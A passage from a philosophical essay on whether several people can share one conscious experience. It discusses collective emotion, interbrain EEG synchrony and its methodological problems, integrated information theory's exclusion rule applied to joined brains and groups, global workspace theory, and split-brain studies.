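Some philosophers think that people can share a feeling without any connection between their brains. In their best-known example, from the early twentieth-century German philosopher Max Scheler, a father and mother stand beside the body of their child. Scheler thought that they feel the same sorrow together, and that this is different from each grieving separately while knowing that the other is grieving too. He contrasted the parents, whose sorrow is about the child, with a friend who arrives and feels sorry for them because they are suffering.

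Hans Bernhard Schmid, a philosopher who writes about collective emotion, takes the idea of a single sorrow literally. He argues that both parents can take part in one feeling, which they experience as "ours" and not as "mine". His view differs from the idea of a group mind that grieves in addition to its members, because the mother and father are the ones who feel the sorrow.

Dan Zahavi objects that people can share an experience only if they remain distinct. If the parents' feelings fused completely, there would no longer be two people feeling something together. On his view, each parent has their own grief, but it depends on the other's, and each is aware of facing the loss with the other.

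Zahavi convincingly objects to the idea that the parents merge into one subject, but Schmid can reply that one feeling has two distinct subjects. Cochrane says the same about the twins' pain. Zahavi also holds that every experience carries a tacit sense of being one's own, which seems to tie each experience to one person. But Tatiana's remark about the headache suggests that a person might feel a pain as her own and also believe it was her sister's.

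A greater difficulty for Schmid is that the parents appear to fail the test Cochrane proposed for the twins. If a doctor gives the father a sedative, his grief becomes duller, but the mother's stays as sharp unless she notices the change in him. If someone can change how the grief feels to one parent without changing how it feels to the other, there are two griefs, however much each affects the other.

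Schmid could reply that Cochrane's test is the wrong way to count emotions. Perhaps the parents' grief is one thing, like a conversation, which can continue while one speaker is tired or distracted. That would explain why it seems wrong to describe the parents as two people who happen to be sad in the same room. But a conversation consists of what each person says, and the grief could likewise consist of what each parent feels. To show that the parents have a single experience in the sense that the twins might, Schmid would need to find something that connects them as the thalamic bridge connects the twins. As far as anyone knows, the parents can affect each other's feelings only through what they see, hear and touch.

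## Whether synchronised brains form one conscious system

Parents who grieve together affect each other only through their senses, but two people's brain rhythms can synchronise even during this kind of contact. In *What binds us?*, Valencia and Froese (2020) argue that such synchrony could let two people share one experience. They present this as an answer to Clark, who thought signals passing through the body were too slow to be part of experience.

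### What it means for two brains to keep in step

Hyperscanning means recording brain activity in two or more people at the same time. Several kinds of scanner can do this, but the argument about timing relies on EEG, which registers electrical changes within milliseconds. Each person wears electrodes, and a common time signal lets researchers line up the recordings. The neuroscientist Read Montague, who developed hyperscanning, compared scanning only one person in a social exchange to studying a synapse by watching only one of the two neurons it joins.

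Researchers group the brain's rhythms into bands by frequency. In *From Micro to Macro*, Young, Robbins and Shelat (2022) put theta at 3 to 8 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), alpha at 8 to 12, beta at 12 to 27 and gamma at 27 to 100. *Investigating EEG Interbrain Synchrony Methods* explains synchrony with an observation by the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens. Two pendulum clocks on a shared wooden support fell into a common rhythm because each clock's swing moved the support slightly.

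A common measure of synchrony is the phase-locking value. If φ_A and φ_B are the points that two people's rhythms have reached in their cycles, and a researcher compares them at N moments, then:

PLV = (1/N) × |Σ e^(i(φ_A − φ_B))|

Each comparison contributes an arrow of length one, whose direction depends on the gap between the two rhythms. If the gap stays constant, all the arrows point the same way and the value is 1. If the gap keeps changing, the arrows mostly cancel out and the value is close to 0. Two accurate clocks in different cities would also score 1, so a high value doesn't show that either rhythm affects the other.

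### Interaction or shared surroundings

Two people's brains can respond alike without any contact between them. De Felice, Chand and colleagues (2025), in *Relational neuroscience*, describe an experiment in which people watched the same film in a scanner, one after another, and showed similar brain activity. They compare this to two digestive systems processing the same meal.

To find out whether interaction adds to synchrony, researchers compare conditions that are as alike as possible except that people interact in only one of them. They also pair each person's recording afterwards with that of someone from a different pair who did the same task. These two people never interacted with each other, so any synchrony between them can't come from interaction.

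Toppi, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating Cooperative Behavior in Ecological Settings*, used both methods with six airline crews, each with a captain and a first officer. The crews flew from Rome to Pisa in a simulator. The pilots had to cooperate closely during take-off and landing, but during the cruise one flew while the other did a separate computer task. Before landing, the researchers made the captain's instruments fail, so the first officer had to take over.

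The team looked for links in the theta and alpha bands, meaning that activity in one pilot's brain helped to predict activity in the other's. Five of the six crews had more links during take-off and landing than during the cruise. However, real crews had significantly more links than re-paired ones only during landing. Valencia and Froese cite the study as showing that cooperation produced synchrony during both take-off and landing, but the comparison with re-paired crews supports this only for landing.

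They also describe an experiment in which 30 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Participants always played each other, but in one condition the researchers told them that their partner was a computer. Their theta and alpha rhythms matched more closely when they believed they were playing a person, so belief evidently made a difference. However, they also cooperated more when they believed this, which might explain some of the difference in synchrony.

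Re-pairing has a weakness too. Two pilots in the same cockpit react to an alarm at the same time, but pilots from different crews may react at slightly different times, and their recordings could match less well for that reason alone. *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* (2024) supports this worry with simulations. When the researchers shuffled the information the simulated brains were processing but kept the timing the same, synchrony fell only slightly. Two people's brains may therefore synchronise because they are processing something at the same time, even if they are processing different things.

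Friends may also have similar brain activity for reasons unrelated to their current interaction. De Felice and colleagues describe a study in which friends responded more alike to a film than people who were not friends, even though the researchers scanned everyone separately.

### The argument from fast rhythms

Clark's objection relies on theories that tie experience to very precise timing in the brain. Valencia and Froese accept these theories, but reply that interacting people synchronise even in the fast gamma band, and cite four EEG studies.

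| Task | Participants | Result in the gamma band |
|---|---|---|
| Card game between two teams | 14 | Links between teammates but not between opponents |
| Imitating a partner's hand movements | 18 | Synchrony when the partners' movements matched |
| Counting silently in time with a partner | 90 | More synchrony after reading about a threat to one's own group |
| Social contact between couples or strangers | 104 | Synchrony in romantic couples but not in strangers |

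Valencia and Froese argue that if fast synchrony binds activity within one brain into a single experience, and the same kind of synchrony occurs between brains, then it could also bind activity across brains into a single experience. They also point out that slow rhythms in the brain help to control fast ones, and suggest that slow exchanges of looks and gestures could help to control fast rhythms across two people.

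On this view, some of one person's brain activity would become part of the physical basis of the other's experience, not just a cause of it. The two people would remain separate subjects, but they could take part in one experience, which would explain why some moments feel like "ours".

The gamma studies are relevant to Clark's objection but don't answer it. They show that fast rhythms in two brains can match, whereas Clark was concerned with how quickly signals can pass between a brain and the world. One cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, but people usually take around 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so partners can't adjust to each other cycle by cycle. A sudden laugh might instead reset the fast rhythms in both brains at about the same moment, and the rhythms could then stay synchronised briefly without fast signals passing between the brains. Clark could accept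 this and still regard each person as an outside cause of the other's experience.

The point about slow rhythms has a similar problem. Slow rhythms inside a brain operate alongside a dense network of fast connections, and no such network links two people in conversation. Valencia and Froese would need to show that the slow exchange between them is enough by itself, which Clark doubts.

Gamma activity is also hard to measure through the scalp, because muscles produce electrical signals at similar frequencies. Toppi and colleagues excluded the beta and gamma bands because their recordings contained too many of these and other unwanted signals. In the study of couples, gamma synchrony was concentrated in moments when partners looked at each other and showed positive emotion, which is also when people tend to smile. Researchers try to remove muscle signals, but any that remain could make two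 recordings look more alike.

Young and colleagues go further than Valencia and Froese and propose that synchronised people could merge into a larger conscious system while keeping their own experiences. They accept that the signals between people are mostly slow, such as speech and breathing. They rely on General Resonance Theory, which holds that all matter has at least a rudimentary capacity for consciousness and that things that resonate together can form a more complex conscious whole. They admit that there isn't enough evidence to say that such group consciousness exists. They also use Huygens's clocks to illustrate how small conscious things combine into larger ones, which is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that clocks are conscious.

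### Disputed measurements

The evidence for synchrony depends on statistical methods that researchers still dispute. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, tested the most widely used measures on simulated signals and found that they detected connections that did not exist. The measures also showed false connections between real people whose brains he had recorded separately, because recordings made under the same conditions resemble each other.

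The length of each stretch of recording also affects how synchronised two brains appear. Rhythms at 10 Hz and 10.3 Hz drift apart by less than a third of a cycle in one second, so they look fairly well synchronised. Over ten seconds they drift apart by three whole cycles, and the phase-locking value falls to about zero. One-second stretches are common, but in *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies*, Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2024) found that stretches of one second or less can exaggerate synchrony when there is no strong interaction.

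Longer recordings raise a different problem, because people's brains have different natural frequencies. Avendano-Diaz, Sothmann and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-brain functional connectivity*, calculated that about 52% of pairs would differ by more than 1 Hz in their main alpha rhythm. They then simulated 30 pairs with realistic differences, and only two had phase-locking values close to that of a pair with identical frequencies. A high value might therefore reflect similar natural rhythms rather than deep engagement between two people.

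A measure of how closely two rhythms strengthen and weaken together was much less sensitive to these differences. But it doesn't track timing within each cycle, so it can't provide the evidence of precise timing that Valencia and Froese need.

The results are also inconsistent. Valencia and Froese report that links between brains appear during cooperation but not competition, but *Brain-to-Brain Coupling in the Gamma-Band as a Marker of Shared Intentionality* (2020) found theta synchrony in both, and slightly more in competition. *Neural synchrony is shaped by both relationship type and task demands* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which mothers and their children were less synchronised than adult friends or romantic partners. *Neuroscientists find a teamwork paradox* (Dolan, 2026) describes another in which people's brain activity aligned when they played a video game together, but this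 did not necessarily make them play better.

Froese has changed his prediction. In *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* (2024), Froese, Loh and Putri proposed that personal involvement in an interaction makes a person's brain activity less regular, which lowers its synchrony with the other person's. They illustrated this by simulating two brains of ten oscillators each. The average correlation between the brains was 0.32 when the oscillators' natural frequencies ranged from 39 to 41 Hz, but 0.045 when they ranged from 30 to 50 Hz.

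They still think that synchrony helps people act together, but that involvement reduces it. This could explain the mixed results, but it is a problem for the 2020 paper's prediction that people would feel a stronger sense of sharing when more activity was integrated across their brains. If a close encounter can raise or lower synchrony, the amount of synchrony can't by itself show how much two people share.

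### Putting two brains in step

Valencia and Froese propose an experiment in which researchers would change the synchrony between two people's brains instead of only recording it. The two people would cooperate on a task while weak alternating currents passed through their scalps. One pattern of current would synchronise their brain rhythms, and another would desynchronise them. Valencia and Froese expect the participants to feel more connected when their rhythms are synchronised.

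Novembre and Iannetti (2021) explain in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can* that recording alone cannot show whether synchrony helps people interact or just results from their seeing and doing the same things. They describe experiments in which synchronised currents applied to both people's brains improved their interaction. Currents at 20 Hz helped pairs tap their fingers in time, and currents at 6 Hz helped students learn from an instructor.

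A later experiment used gamma-band currents at 40 Hz. *Shared intentionality modulates interpersonal neural synchronization at the establishment of communication system* (2023) reports that synchrony between resting partners rose to 0.33 with synchronised currents, compared with 0.27 for both sham stimulation and currents that were out of step. *Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders*, a 2024 review, lists 70 pairs for this experiment and reports that those with synchronised currents also communicated more accurately. But *Neural Synchrony and Network Dynamics in Social Interaction* (2022) calls the results of such stimulation inconsistent and mentions a study of pairs drumming together that had an unexpected outcome.

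These experiments are fair evidence that synchrony can affect what people do together. If Valencia and Froese's experiment worked, it would show that synchrony can also affect how close people feel. It would not show that they share an experience, because each person could have their own feeling of closeness, as two people might after a glass of wine.

Researchers could also give the same current to two strangers in separate buildings. The strangers' brain rhythms might match closely, although neither person would influence the other. Valencia and Froese could reply that they are interested only in "true" synchrony, in which two people adjust to each other. That restriction is reasonable, but it means that matching rhythms are not enough to join two brains. The mutual adjustment has to join them, and it depends on the slow signals that Clark thought could only cause experience.

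Recent work on feelings of connection leaves the same gap, because each participant reported only their own feelings. *Making new connections* (2026) reports that people who felt more connected after a conversation had also shown more synchrony in the default-mode network, which is active during daydreaming. Average synchrony was 0.071 for those who reported high connection and −0.004 for those who reported low connection. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship in three other networks, though some of the estimated effects there were not much smaller.

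An experiment on pain shows more clearly how synchrony differs from sharing an experience. Valencia and Froese describe a study of 44 people in pairs, in which one partner received a painful stimulus and the other observed. Holding hands during the pain increased synchrony in the alpha band. When synchrony was greater, the person receiving the stimulus felt less pain and the observer judged that pain more accurately. But someone can judge a pain accurately without feeling it. *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* (2026) warns that two people's brains may align while their emotions or stress levels differ.

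Synchrony might still matter to other kinds of sharing. In *Synchronized Minds*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) suggest treating it as an early form of collective intentionality, the capacity to have aims and attitudes together. On List's account, a group can have aims of its own without any experience, so this proposal could be right even if Valencia and Froese are wrong.

### Direct links between brains

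A machine that connects two brains can bypass the eyes and ears. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues connected three people playing a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see whether the falling block needed turning. Each answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and a computer worked out the answer from their EEG. The third person, the "receiver", couldn't see where the block had to fit. For a yes, the machine sent a magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head that made them see a flash of light, and for a no, it sent a pulse too weak to produce one.

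The receiver then decided whether to turn the block, and the senders had one chance to correct the decision. Five groups of three people made the right choice in 81.25% of trials on average, compared with about half expected from guessing. The two senders each gave one yes-or-no answer per round for two rounds, so the receiver got at most four bits of information per block.

By comparison, the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of a human brain, has roughly 200 million nerve fibres, each of which can carry many impulses. The flashes were also a code that the receiver had to interpret, and the senders could have conveyed the same answers by switching a lamp on and off. Nothing suggests that the receiver saw the block as the senders saw it or felt them deciding.

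Nobody knows how many connections two brains would need to share an experience, or whether the number is what matters. Integrated information theory gives one account of when two systems become one. The Hogan twins' thalamic bridge seems a more promising case of shared experience than BrainNet because it is living tissue, and the twins apparently feel some of each other's sensations without having learned a code.

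### What would count as a joint experience

Synchrony alone is hard to use as evidence that two people share one experience, because their reports could be the same without it. Suppose each brain went through exactly the same activity as in a close conversation, but one did so an hour after the other. The brains would no longer be synchronised, but both people would still say the same things about how close they felt, because what they say depends on activity in their own brains. If synchrony had made their experience a joint one, neither person could tell that this had changed.

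A much denser link between brains could provide better evidence. Suppose a woman can't see smooth motion because she has lost area MT, and engineers connect her brain to her sister's so that she can use her sister's intact MT. She sees smooth motion while the link is on, and when researchers briefly suppress the sister's MT, both women stop seeing smooth motion at the same time. This would be good evidence that both women's experiences depend on the same brain tissue.

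To test whether the women had a single experience of motion, researchers could then use Cochrane's test and try to alter it for one sister but not the other. If precise and repeated attempts failed, a single experience would become more plausible, but a critic could still say that each woman's brain turned the signals from MT into a separate experience.

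## Whether integrated information sets the boundary

To decide whether the two linked sisters would have one experience of motion or two, we need a rule for when connected brains make up one subject. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory provides one. It gives each physical system a score, called phi, for how much information the whole system generates beyond its parts taken separately. In the theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest score is conscious.

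### What phi measures

The theory starts from features that its defenders think every experience must have. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, illustrate them with someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person and is this particular experience. It has parts, such as the bed and the body lying on it, but the person does not experience its left side separately from its right. It is definite, because it includes the scene in front of the person but not the wall behind their head.

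Albantakis and colleagues then argue that a physical system can have these features only if its parts affect one another so closely that cutting the system in two would destroy some of what it does.

A digital camera fails this test because it has no integrated information. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, point out that a camera with a million light sensors can be in 2^1,000,000 different states, so it can produce a great deal of information. But each sensor responds only to its own small part of the scene, whatever the other sensors are doing.

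Engel and Malone use an older version of phi that is easy to work out for a tiny system:

phi = Σ H(Mₖ earlier | Mₖ later) − H(X earlier | X later)

H is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. X is the whole system, and each Mₖ is one of its parts. The sum adds up your uncertainty about each part's earlier state when you know only that part's later state. You then subtract your uncertainty about the whole system's earlier state when you know its later state.

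Suppose two switches can each be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. If each switch reverses itself every second, you can work out its previous state from its present one, so there is no uncertainty for either switch or for the pair, and phi is 0. If each switch instead copies the other's previous state, you can't work out a switch's past from its own present state, which leaves one bit of uncertainty for each switch. But you can work out both past states from the two present states together, which leaves no uncertainty for the pair, so phi is (1 + 1) − 0 = 2 bits.

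A larger system can be cut in many places, and the theory uses the cut that makes the least difference. Two dense networks joined only by a weak link therefore have a low joint phi. *System Integrated Information* calls such weak places "fault lines" and uses small model networks to show how they reduce phi.

The 2023 version of the theory instead calculates phi from what each state of the system would cause if someone set the system to that state. It also separates the score that fixes a conscious system's boundary from capital phi (Φ), which measures how much consciousness the system has.

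### The exclusion rule

Many overlapping systems have some integrated information. Your brain without any one of its neurons, for example, presumably scores nearly as high as your whole brain. To avoid treating all of these systems as separate subjects, the theory includes an exclusion postulate, which counts only the highest-scoring system among those that overlap.

Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, A, B and C. On its own, A scores 0.04. All three units together score 0.13, but A and B without C score 0.17. Because A and B have the highest score, they form the conscious system, or "complex", and C is outside it. One then looks for the highest score among the remaining units, and repeats this until the whole network is sorted into complexes that don't overlap.

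Proponents of the theory defend the rule on the grounds that experience is definite and that "what exists is what exists the most". Tononi has also argued that one conscious system is a simpler explanation than many overlapping ones.

### Two brains that become one

Suppose two people's brains each have a phi of 100, and engineers gradually add connections between them. The figure is invented, because nobody can calculate phi for a real brain.

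| Score of the joined pair | Highest-scoring system | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Each separate brain | Two |
| 99 | Each separate brain | Two |
| 101 | The joined pair | One |
| 140 | The joined pair | One |

While the pair scores 60, there are two subjects, however much information passes between them. If the score rises to 140, one subject replaces the two original people. The pair only has to beat the score of each brain, not their combined total of 200. Both brains might still be working, and both bodies might still walk around and answer to their old names. But Albantakis and colleagues hold that overlapping systems with lower scores are "excluded from existence", a phrase that *Only consciousness truly exists?*, a critique of the theory, emphasizes.

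Two subjects become one as soon as the pair's score passes 100. A few extra connections might be enough, and they might barely change what either body did. The theory also implies that if someone gradually weakened the fibres between the two halves of a single brain, its one experience would at some point suddenly split into two.

The result is stranger when the two brains have different scores. Suppose Ana's brain scores 150, Ben's scores 100 and the pair scores 140. Ana's brain has the highest score, so it forms a complex, and the pair is ruled out because it overlaps with her brain. Ben's brain doesn't overlap with Ana's, so it forms a complex too and he remains conscious. If Ana's score fell to 130 while the pair's stayed at 140, the pair would form the complex instead, and Ben would no longer have a separate consciousness, even though nothing in his brain had changed.

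### Shared pains, organs and tools

Integrated information theory implies that two subjects cannot share part of an experience, because it holds that conscious systems never overlap. Cochrane thinks Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are connected, may share a single pain while remaining two people. But on this theory, the processes that make up a pain cannot belong to both girls, so the twins must either have two matching pains or be one subject. The theory probably favors two subjects, because the bridge between their brains seems to be a thin link between two much denser networks.

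It similarly implies that the area MT used by both sisters, which one of them was born with, could belong to only one complex. If it remained part of that sister's complex, the other would receive signals from it and have her own experience of motion. Anyone who finds Cochrane's argument convincing therefore has a reason to reject exclusion, though not necessarily the rest of the theory.

The theory also puts the boundary of a person's experience well inside the skin, and perhaps inside the brain. The cerebellum contains more neurons than the cortex but, as far as anyone knows, does not produce consciousness. List reports that the theory's defenders attribute this to its much lower integration. If the cerebellum is outside the complex, Hanna's heart and glands are unlikely to be inside it. They would be background conditions, as Hanna considers air to be.

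The case of tools depends on influence in both directions. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* sets out the current formula, in which φc measures how far a system's power over its own causes depends on the whole, and φe does the same for its effects:

φs = min(φc, φe)

The system gets the lower of the two scores. A device that sent signals to a brain but received none back would therefore not form a complex with it. Otto and his notebook affect each other, but only when he reads or writes, so cutting the link between them would lose very little compared with cutting through his brain. A blind person's cane is more closely connected to its user, but the signals still pass through a hand.

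Diva's chip could be part of her experience if its components and her neurons influenced one another as closely as the lost tissue and its neighbours did. A chip that produced the same answers through a one-way series of steps would not qualify, even if she could do division just as well with it. The theory thus replaces Chalmers's unclear requirement of "direct" access with one that is measurable in principle and that an object outside the skull could meet. But it does not support the view that an apple is part of the experience of seeing it.

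### List's argument and Kramer's reply

List expects companies and courts to have very little integrated information, for three reasons. Large organisations divide into departments that depend more on their own staff than on one another. A board of directors would still function fairly well if a random process replaced one of its members. Most of an organisation's information processing happens inside individual people. List concludes that no ordinary organisation's phi would come close to a rat's or a mouse's.

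He has a separate argument from exclusion. Even if a company had a substantial score, its employees' brains would presumably score higher, and their consciousness would rule out the company's.

List's argument requires only that high phi be necessary for a high level of consciousness. This protects it from an objection by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described a possible system that does one difficult but mechanical calculation and would have very high phi without showing anything like intelligence. List can agree that such a system feels nothing. However, the argument from exclusion needs the stronger claim that a system with higher phi prevents every system it overlaps with from being conscious.

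In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Max Kramer replies that List's reasons apply to only some groups. A public relations department may not care what human resources is doing, but if a random process replaced one player in a tennis doubles pair, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples often rely on each other to remember things, so some of what the couple knows depends on both people. Soldiers in a platoon constantly exchange information about the enemy and their supplies, and Kramer thinks a platoon might see and hear as a unit during a battle, though it probably wouldn't have a sense of touch.

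On this account, a group's consciousness would come and go with its tasks. A corporation would have none while its staff were at home.

The tennis example answers List's point about boards well, because the players' movements depend on each other, but it doesn't show that their joint phi is high. Kramer counts the information that is relevant to a group's task, whereas phi depends on all the causal connections in a physical system, whatever they are used for. A cut between the two players would break a few exchanges of glances, shouts and movements, which is far fewer connections than a cut through either player's brain would break. Kramer's examples therefore allow that some group could have a high phi, perhaps one with far better links between its members, but they don't suggest that tennis pairs or platoons already have it.

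### Measurements of groups

Engel and Malone calculated a form of phi for 68 groups of four people who had worked together on tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles and remembering details of videos. Some groups talked face to face and others used text chat. At each moment, Engel and Malone recorded only which members were speaking or sending a message. They also scored each group's collective intelligence based on its performance across all the tasks.

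Groups with higher phi tended to have higher collective intelligence, with a correlation of 0.370 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation fell to 0.290 without one unusually low-scoring group. In face-to-face groups, phi was highest when calculated between moments two seconds apart, which is about how long people take to hear a remark and respond.

They also studied the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles, counting an editor as active at the moment of each edit. Groups of editors had higher phi for articles in the top two quality grades than for articles in the next two, and the lowest phi for articles in the lowest grade. This relationship remained statistically significant after they controlled for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor. But in a preprint with the same title, Engel and Malone (2017) compared each grade with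 the lowest one, using the same controls, and found a clear difference for the second-highest grade but not for the highest.

For the internet, they analysed one-minute samples of traffic through a connection in San Jose, taken about every six months over six years. Each sample contained between about 200,000 and 1.6 million machines, so they calculated phi for sets of 100. Phi rose over the six years in sets of machines that had sent data to one another, with regression coefficients between 1.68 and 1.72 for three ways of choosing the machines. In randomly chosen sets, the coefficient was −0.26 and there was no significant trend. They had to adjust for a change of recording equipment partway through.

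The size of these groups made the calculations difficult. There are 8,191 ways to divide a group of 14 in two, and more than 10²⁹ ways to divide a group of 100. For the Wikipedia and internet data, Engel and Malone therefore treated each editor or machine as a separate part instead of looking for the weakest cut. In about two-thirds of the internet calculations, the method at first gave no value or an impossible one, so they had to remove the machines whose activity varied least.

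In the preprint, Engel and Malone write that their results "don't prove that groups can be conscious", which they consider mainly a philosophical question, but they think the results fit the intuition that conscious beings perform better when they are more conscious. In the published version, they omit this discussion and write only that well-performing groups seem to have the kinds of complexity that neuroscientists consider necessary, but not sufficient, for consciousness.

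This caution is justified because a record of which of four people are speaking contains at most four bits at any moment, so these scores can't show how a group compares with a brain. Engel and Malone also observed what the groups did, whereas the theory's measure requires knowing what would happen if someone put the group into each of its possible states. A lively discussion could raise both phi and performance without the group feeling anything. *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* applies a later version of phi to real schools of fish, but it also reduces each animal to a 0 or a 1 at each moment.

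### Whether exclusion is only there to rule out groups

Schwitzgebel once thought that Tononi's theory clearly implied that groups could be conscious. Tononi then adopted exclusion. In *Why Tononi should rethink his rejection* (2012), Schwitzgebel notes that Tononi defends this rule partly on the grounds that it seems absurd for a third consciousness to emerge when two people talk. He doubts that Tononi should give this intuition much weight. His doubt seems reasonable, because the theory already attributes a tiny amount of consciousness to some very simple systems, which many people also find absurd.

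Without the rule, the theory would also imply that a single brain contains an enormous number of overlapping subjects, one for each slightly different set of neurons with some integrated information. A defender of the theory would therefore need a rule like this even if people never formed groups.

It is less clear that the rule follows from the nature of experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* states the starting point: "Every experience has borders." Kramer accepts this but points out that several people can watch the same scene and each have a definite experience of it. A group and its members could likewise each have an experience with its own borders. If experience is definite, each subject's experience must stop somewhere, but this doesn't rule out two subjects sharing part of their physical basis.

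In a preprint, Engel and Malone raise another problem by imagining a future democracy whose citizens are all connected online, through connections that keep improving. If the democracy's phi rose above that of the individual citizens, exclusion would imply that they all suddenly became unconscious, even if nothing inside their heads had changed. This is awkward for a theory on which consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that it exists for the system itself and doesn't depend on anything outside.

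Engel and Malone suggest weakening or dropping the rule. Without it, the two joined brains could each stay conscious when the pair scored 140, and the pair could be conscious as well. List would lose his argument from exclusion, but he could still argue that actual groups score so low that their experience would be negligible.

### A control room with a global workspace

Global workspace theory could imply something very different about the same organisation. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain that the workspace can hold only a little information at once, so information from the specialised parts, or modules, competes for a place in it. The workspace then combines what gets in, works towards a consistent picture, and sends the result back to the modules.

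An emergency control room during a flood could meet these requirements. The police, the ambulance service, the engineers and the weather office each deal with their own reports. Only the most urgent reports reach the controllers, who have one screen and limited time. If two reports disagree about which bridge has collapsed, the controllers try to settle on one account before they act. They then send that account to every service, and each service uses it in its own work.

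Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast a workspace, in which modules pool their information, with a "pairwise" arrangement, in which modules communicate directly with one another. A company whose departments only email one another would not have a workspace, however many emails they sent. On this theory, whether an organisation is conscious could therefore depend on how its departments share information, including in meetings.

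The control room might have a low phi, since the services could carry on for a while without it. Even if its phi were high, exclusion would rule out its being conscious as long as the controllers' brains had a higher phi. Global workspace theory, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, has no such rule, so the room and the people in it could all be conscious.

A supporter of the theory could still deny that the room feels anything. Neuroscientists who defend it say information enters the workspace through "ignition", in which one pattern of neural activity suddenly takes over and suppresses competing patterns. If consciousness requires neurons that do this, no control room is conscious. If it requires only the same organisation, as functionalists think, the controllers' decision to act on one report and ignore the rest might be close enough to ignition. List's doubt would remain, since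 he thinks a workspace may explain only awareness.

### How both theories stand after the tests

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the two theories against each other with 256 participants. Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions in advance, and researchers who favored neither collected and analysed the data. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team measured brain activity with functional MRI in 120 participants, magnetic recordings in 102, and electrodes inside the brain in 34 patients.

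Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would hold the content of an experience for as long as it lasted and would stay synchronised throughout. When researchers tested this, activity at 25 of 657 electrodes there lasted as long as the image was shown, but they didn't find the sustained synchrony.

Workspace theorists predicted two bursts of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain: one when an image appeared and a second when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there showed both bursts. The team could tell from prefrontal activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object, but found little sign there of which way the face was turned. They could tell both from activity at the back of the brain.

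*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and notes that the team declined to declare a winner. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi co-authored, describes a further test in non-human primates and mice.

These results have limited bearing on group consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, and they point out that a theorist could change those claims and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core. The experiment didn't measure phi or compare overlapping systems, so it leaves open whether exclusion is true and whether a workspace made of people would be conscious.

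To test exclusion, researchers would have to change which of two overlapping systems scored higher on integrated information. For example, they could gradually block the fibres between the halves of a patient's brain, since the theory predicts that consciousness would split suddenly. But the half that controls speech might go on describing its experience as though nothing had happened, and the other half might be unable to contradict it.

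## Whether minds must be separate and countable

Integrated information theory always gives a whole number of subjects, because its exclusion rule does not allow conscious systems to overlap. Most people also assume, without any theory, that a room can contain two minds or three, but not two and a half. Some split-brain patients are hard to count in this way, and so are some hypothetical groups whose members think almost as one.

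### After surgeons divide a brain

Split-brain surgery, or callosotomy, cuts the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the two halves of the brain. It is less drastic than hemispherotomy because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, each half keeps its connections with the senses and muscles. Researchers can therefore test the two halves separately. Whatever appears to the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left one can speak.

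Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing such patients in the 1960s. When a picture appeared on the left, patients typically said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, describes a patient, Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and could not say why. In another test, researchers showed a digit on Joe's left. He guessed aloud what it was while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he got it right. This looks like two people playing a guessing game, but one person who knew the answer and had trouble saying it might behave the same way.

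The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a patient asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. She raised three fingers on her right hand and one on her left, and then her hands began to fight.

In daily life, however, split-brain patients seem ordinary, and they report feeling unchanged. Some laboratory results also suggest unity. Most patients can't tell whether two shapes match when there is one on each side of their view, but they can tell whether two sloping lines would meet in the middle. They can also report a flash of light anywhere in view, with either hand or by speaking. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.

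In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto and colleagues studied two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Neither could compare things shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But both could report what had appeared and where, well above chance, and they did so equally well with either hand or in words. This was true even when the patients felt confident, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

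Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz think the two halves may instead cue each other. If one hemisphere sees something and makes the eyes or face move slightly, the other could learn from the movement. The halves might also exchange signals through deeper structures that the surgeon doesn't cut, or each might partly control the arm on its own side. Any of these could let two minds act together, so coordination alone does not show that there is only one mind.

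### One centimetre of fibres

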